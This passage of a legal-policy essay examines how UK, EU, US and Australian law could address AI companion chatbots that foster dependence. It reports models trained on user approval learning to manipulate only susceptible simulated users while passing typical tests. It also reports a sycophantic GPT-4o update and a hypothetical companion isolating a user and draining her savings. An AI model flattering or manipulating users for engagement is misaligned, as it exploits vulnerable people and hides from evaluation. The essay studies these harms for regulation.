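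The offence does apply to a person who uses a chatbot as a tool. A husband who sets up his wife's AI companion to speak badly of her friends is personally connected to her, and he can commit the offence through software much as he could through a forged letter.

### Companies and their senior managers

A company can in principle commit most crimes, but prosecutors used to have to prove that someone at the very top, who counted as its "directing mind and will", was guilty. McGlynn and colleagues, who describe the law as it stood on 9 March 2026, criticise this rule because many people in a large company may contribute to harmful design choices.

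Parliament has since widened the rule. Under section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June, an organisation also commits any offence that a senior manager commits while acting within their actual or apparent authority. A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in running, or deciding how to run, a substantial part of the organisation's activities. A similar test had applied to economic crimes since December 2023, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's note *Corporate criminal liability identification doctrine extended for all offences*. The head of a companion product may now be senior enough for their offence to make the company liable, even if the chief executive knew nothing about it.

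This is of limited help because the manager must personally commit the offence. Under section 76, the manager would have to be personally connected to the user. Prosecutors also cannot combine what different people knew. Suppose a researcher finds that certain farewell messages frighten some users, and a product head who has never seen the research approves the messages. Unless the offence covers what the product head ought to have known, there may be no guilty manager, in which case the company is not guilty either.

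The change could matter more for child sexual offences. Most of these can be committed only by "a person aged 18 or over", which McGlynn and colleagues read as an implicit exemption for companies. Section 250 makes the company guilty through a human manager, who will almost certainly be over 18, so age is probably no longer an obstacle, but the manager's state of mind still is. Sexual communication with a child requires a purpose of sexual gratification, and causing or inciting a child to engage in sexual activity requires intention. A manager who lets a companion flirt with teenagers to keep them subscribed is acting for money rather than sexual gratification.

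It may also be unclear which company to prosecute. McGlynn and colleagues describe Chub AI, a roleplay service whose users can choose models made by other companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. On Character.AI, one user may write a character that another user talks to. If the character is cruel, its author, the platform and the person who kept the conversation going have all contributed.

### Dependence that nobody intended

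A groomer usually has some idea of what he wants, but an AI companion can learn to make people dependent without anyone at the company intending it. Developers often train a model to give more of the replies that users approve of or that keep them talking. If lonely users approve or keep talking when the companion tells them to stay in, this training will make it say so more often.

In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models to win the approval of simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate them. When only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the models learned to manipulate those users and treated the rest acceptably. A company that tested such a model on typical users might find nothing wrong.

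Something similar happened with a real product the following year. McGlynn and colleagues recount how OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then its flagship model, on 25 April 2025, giving more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, although OpenAI had instructed it in writing not to be sycophantic. Some expert testers had said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because it did well on the standard tests and the users who tried it liked it. Three days later, OpenAI began withdrawing it. The company admitted that it had made the wrong decision and had not tested specifically for sycophancy before release.

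Replika's maker has acknowledged that upvotes can train its model to produce likable replies over accurate ones. In its example, a user writes "I'm not good enough" and the model agrees. The company says that extra training against harmful replies worked reasonably well "in short contexts", but this offers limited reassurance because people use the product for years.

### Intention, "ought to know" and effect

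Suppose that Theo's maker trained it to maximise the number of users who return each day, and that Theo learned to discourage Claire from seeing her friends. Whether the company is at fault depends on which test a court applies.

A test of intention would probably not be met at first. It becomes easier to meet if a manager reads a report describing the effect and changes nothing, though he could still say that he tolerated Claire's isolation without aiming at it. Civil judges sometimes infer intention in such cases. McGlynn and colleagues cite a High Court decision about child grooming in which the judge inferred an intention to cause distress because the consequences were too obvious for the defendant to deny. That reasoning applies more easily to a company that knows what its product does than to one that has never checked.

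"Ought to know" is a more realistic standard. After the 2024 experiments and the GPT-4o update, a company that trains a companion on user approval would struggle to argue that the result was unforeseeable. But under section 76, what a defendant ought to know depends on the information they had, so a company that never studies its users has a better defence than one that does. If Parliament applied this standard to AI companies, it would need to add a duty to test.

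In *Ferguson v British Gas* (2009), a former customer sued for harassment after receiving a series of bills and threatening letters for money she did not owe. British Gas asked the Court of Appeal to throw the case out before trial, arguing in part that a computer had generated the letters. The court refused, pointing out that people are responsible for programming computers and that a real person had to read the threats. The decision established only that British Gas could be liable, since the case had not yet gone to trial.

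McGlynn and colleagues call the British Gas case potentially analogous. A company would certainly object that somebody at British Gas had approved the wording of the letters, whereas in Claire's case nobody wrote Theo's messages. That difference should not matter much, because the company chose to let a system write to its customers unsupervised and could have read what the system sent.

The bigger limitation is that harassment law deals with conduct that torments people. It could help the Replika users who complained that their companions kept making sexual advances after the users said no. Their complaints would also be evidence of what the company ought to have known, as Ms Ferguson's were. Claire enjoyed being with Theo and never complained, so a harassment claim would not fit her case.

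A "purpose or effect" test does not require a guilty mind. Under the Equality Act 2010, a service provider harasses a customer if unwanted conduct related to a characteristic such as sex has the purpose or effect of violating her dignity or creating a hostile environment. California's definition of coercive control applies the same test to close relationships but does not require the conduct to be unwanted.

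This test best fits behaviour that a system has learned, but it makes causation much more important. Trials like the one by Kirk and colleagues can link a design to dependence across a group of users, but not in any individual user. A regulator could reasonably order a company to change its product on such evidence, because the order would help users as a group. But it would be wrong to imprison a manager for the isolation of one user who might have become isolated anyway.

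### An offence of dangerous deployment

McGlynn and colleagues propose a new offence of dangerous deployment of an AI chatbot. A person or company would commit it by making a chatbot available that carries a substantial risk of producing certain kinds of content, including content that causes or contributes to serious psychological harm to a user. The maximum sentence would be five years in prison. Prosecutors would not have to prove intent or show that a particular manager was guilty. The company would have a defence if it had taken all reasonable steps to deal with the risk, such as testing the chatbot before release, launching it in phases and checking users' ages.

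The model is the Bribery Act 2010, which makes a company guilty of failing to prevent bribery unless it had adequate procedures. The advantage of this approach is that ignorance no longer helps the company, because one that never tested its chatbot will struggle to show that it took reasonable steps.

The proposal also has weaknesses. Nearly every large provider would have to rely on the defence, because a service with hundreds of millions of users is almost certain to contribute to serious harm to somebody. The draft is unclear about the burden of proof. According to the explanation, the company need only produce enough evidence to raise the defence, and the prosecution must then disprove it. But the draft clause requires the company to "prove" that it took the steps, which would normally be a heavier burden.

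The offence would also not cover much cultivated agreement. Claire has spent more than half her savings and is happy about it, so she has suffered no serious psychological harm. The draft also lets victims sue and recover financial losses, but only if the chatbot was likely to produce one of the listed kinds of content.

Parliament has already outlawed one kind of AI tool in a similar way. The section of the 2026 Act headed *Purported intimate image generators* makes it a crime to make or supply software for faking intimate images of people. The ministers Hanson and Levitt explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) that the offence depends on what a reasonable person would think the tool was for. That test works for an app that removes people's clothes in photographs, but it would not work for an AI companion, which a reasonable person would think was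 for company.

The Lords voted for broader chatbot offences on 18 March 2026. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who supported the amendments, told the Lords that they would outlaw "coercive design" and make senior executives personally liable (Hansard for 16 April). According to the law firm RPC's note *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026), the offences would have covered only terrorism, violence and threats to national security or public safety where the user was an adult. For users under 18, they would also have covered content harmful to children, such as pornography and encouragement of suicide. Adults in Claire's position would therefore have gained very little from the amendments.

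The government opposed the amendments, and on 16 April the Lords voted by 121 to 115 not to insist on them (UK Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill*, 2026). They never became law, although RPC's June note described them as still before Parliament.

Ministers preferred to take a power to extend the Online Safety Act to AI services. Section 248 of the 2026 Act allows regulations on illegal AI-generated content and on the use of AI to commit certain serious offences. Ministers must produce draft regulations or report on their progress by the end of December. Lord Hanson said the government shared Kidron's aim and disagreed only about the most effective and enforceable way to achieve it. Kidron replied that the regulations would give parents and children nowhere to go, according to Hansard.

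She is right about redress. For adults, the power to make regulations under section 248 is also limited to illegal content, and the existing offences determine what is illegal. If pressure from a companion is not a crime because the user has no personal connection with the company, the regulations will not treat it as illegal content either.

### Family law, duties of care and product liability

Huntington argues in *AI Companions and Family Law* that legislators should learn from the law that already deals with close relationships. She says family law has long supported good relationships and intervened in abusive ones because of the damage they do to people and to society, even though many people think that relationships are private and the state should stay out of them. She thinks both reasons apply to AI companions. She accepts that a companion's love is an illusion, but says the user's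 attachment is real and makes the user vulnerable.

Her practical suggestions are fairly modest. They include warning labels, design requirements for products that children can use, and some form of licensing for chatbots sold as therapy, since human therapists need a licence. She expects American states to act before Congress, and the public to accept rules for minors more easily than rules for adults. She agrees that consumer law and claims for compensation can help, but says they treat a companion as an ordinary product.

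Family law offers good reasons to act, but its rules are less useful here. Judges can restrain a controlling husband or help his wife leave, whereas a regulator can order a company to redesign an AI companion, which has no liberty to lose. The state also mostly leaves adults' relationships alone until somebody asks for help or a child is at risk, and a contented user like Claire is unlikely to ask.

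Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, want companies that make AI companions to owe their users a general duty of care. A company would have to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and act in its users' best interests, and following a list of specific precautions would not be enough. They mention a similar proposal by Frei and Sparzynski for a fiduciary duty, the duty of loyalty that a trustee or solicitor owes. Under a fiduciary duty, as in Justice McLachlin's judgment in *Norberg v Wynrib*, a court could hold Theo's maker liable without deciding whether Claire's agreement was genuine.

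Fraser and colleagues expect companies to object that they could not know what they were liable for. They say that the same pressure turned Britain's planned duty of care for online platforms into a set of fairly specific rules. A fiduciary duty raises a further problem, which Lina Khan and David Pozen identified in 2019 in a similar proposal for social media companies. Directors already owe loyalty to their company and its shareholders, who profit when users stay longer, so a duty of loyalty to users would conflict with their existing duty.

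That objection is stronger against a business that earns money from every extra hour of use than against one that charges a flat fee. A duty of loyalty would at least rule out some clear abuses, such as taking secret payments for a companion's recommendations. It would be much harder to apply to a companion's warmth, because nobody can say exactly how much affection is in a user's best interests.

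Product liability avoids these questions by making producers pay for harm from defective products even if they were careful. In Britain, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 seems to cover only physical products. According to McGlynn and colleagues, it might apply to a chatbot inside a toy but probably not to one on a phone. The European Union has added software to its definition of a product, but that change does not bind Britain. The Law Commission is reviewing the 1987 Act.

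Product liability would suit a user whose companion encouraged her to hurt herself, but it would not help Claire recover her savings, because the 1987 Act compensates only for injury and damaged property. A negligence claim would require a duty of care, and English courts have not yet decided whether chatbot companies owe one to their users. McGlynn and colleagues warn that even if the courts recognise such a duty, emotional dependence and distress may also go uncompensated, because they may not count as a recognised psychiatric illness.

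### Rules already in force

Fraser and colleagues compare companion laws in New York and California with an Australian online safety code and OpenAI's own policies. The table adds Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which bans certain manipulative systems.

| Rules | What they respond to | Do they protect adults? | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | Forgetting that the companion is not human; suicidal thoughts | Yes | Notices; referral to crisis services |
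| California's companion law | The same, plus sexual material shown to minors | Partly | Notices; referral; limits on content for minors |
| Australia's online safety code | Pornography, self-harm material and instructions for violence | Some, but the focus is on children | Age checks; content blocking |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Manipulation, or exploitation of a vulnerability, that causes or is likely to cause significant harm | Yes | A ban |
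| OpenAI's policies (voluntary) | Distress, delusions and emotional reliance | Yes | Changes in how the model responds |

New York requires a notice at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that. California requires one for adults only if a reasonable person might otherwise think the companion was human. California's law applies more clearly to ChatGPT, because it exempts only systems used solely for purposes such as customer service or productivity. New York exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed for" such purposes, so it is unclear whether that state's law covers ChatGPT. California lets people who suffer harm sue for damages, which partly addresses Kidron's complaint about redress.

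Both American laws rely heavily on disclosure, which is a weak remedy for cultivated agreement. Fraser and colleagues point out that users can have strong feelings for a chatbot even when they know what it is. Claire has never thought that Theo was a man, and reminding her every three hours that he isn't would make her no freer than a solicitor's explanation made Ms Thorne. Fraser and colleagues still support the notices because they cost little and may help some people.

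The Australian code has the strongest enforcement of the regimes compared. Companies must handle complaints, report every year to the regulator and employ safety staff, and they risk penalties of up to 49.9 million Australian dollars. The code also covers sites that distribute AI models, such as Hugging Face, which partly addresses the problem of finding the right company. But it is mainly about what a chatbot might show people, and a companion could isolate a user completely without producing any pornography or instructions for violence.

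Article 5 comes closest to a general rule against cultivated agreement. It bans manipulative or deceptive techniques whose objective or effect is to seriously impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, if she then makes a decision she would not otherwise have made and significant harm is likely. Because effect is enough, a company can't avoid this ban just by saying it had no such objective. Article 5 separately bans exploiting a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.

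The wording is open to dispute, however. The ban on manipulation refers to "purposefully" manipulative techniques, which fits poorly with a test based on effect. A company could argue that the ban doesn't cover a system that learned to manipulate without being designed to. It is also unclear whether loneliness after a divorce is a "specific social situation", or whether losing half one's savings to a subscription is significant harm.

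OpenAI's policies are the only rules in the table that deal directly with dependence and isolation. Under them, the model should respect users' relationships with other people and respond to signs that someone relies on it too much emotionally. Fraser and colleagues consider these policies the most sophisticated attempt so far to deal with harmful relationships, but nobody outside the company can enforce them or see much of how they work.

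None of the rules specifically covers purchases that call for an explanation or the moment when a user tries to leave. These are two of the easiest markers for an investigator to check.

### Relationships that adults value

Many adults would object to state supervision of their AI companions. Fraser and colleagues, who want much more regulation, say research gives little support to the stereotype that users are socially deficient. People value companions because they are reliable, affirming and free of social risk. The companions often add to human relationships without replacing them. Huntington notes that New York State's Office for the Aging gives free AI companions to older people, who have reported good experiences.

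Changes meant to protect users can also hurt them. When OpenAI and Replika each made their systems less intimate, users protested and some described a sense of loss. OpenAI later restored some of the warmth. For someone who talks to a companion every night, a sudden change in its personality may be worse than the dependence it was meant to end. Fraser and colleagues therefore recommend that companies and regulators introduce restrictions gradually and with notice.

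The objection is much stronger against some rules than others. Claire would lose nothing she values if the company had to let her delete Theo in two steps, disclose who pays for its recommendations and wait a day before charging her £1,900. A rule against affectionate language would take away much of what she was paying for. Regulators should start with rules about leaving and spending because these need less evidence to justify.

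Farewells are a harder case, because some adults want a companion that says it will miss them. A company could leave such messages off unless the user asks for them in her first week, and let her turn them off at any time. Her choice then would be better evidence of what she wanted than anything she told Theo in the fourteenth month.
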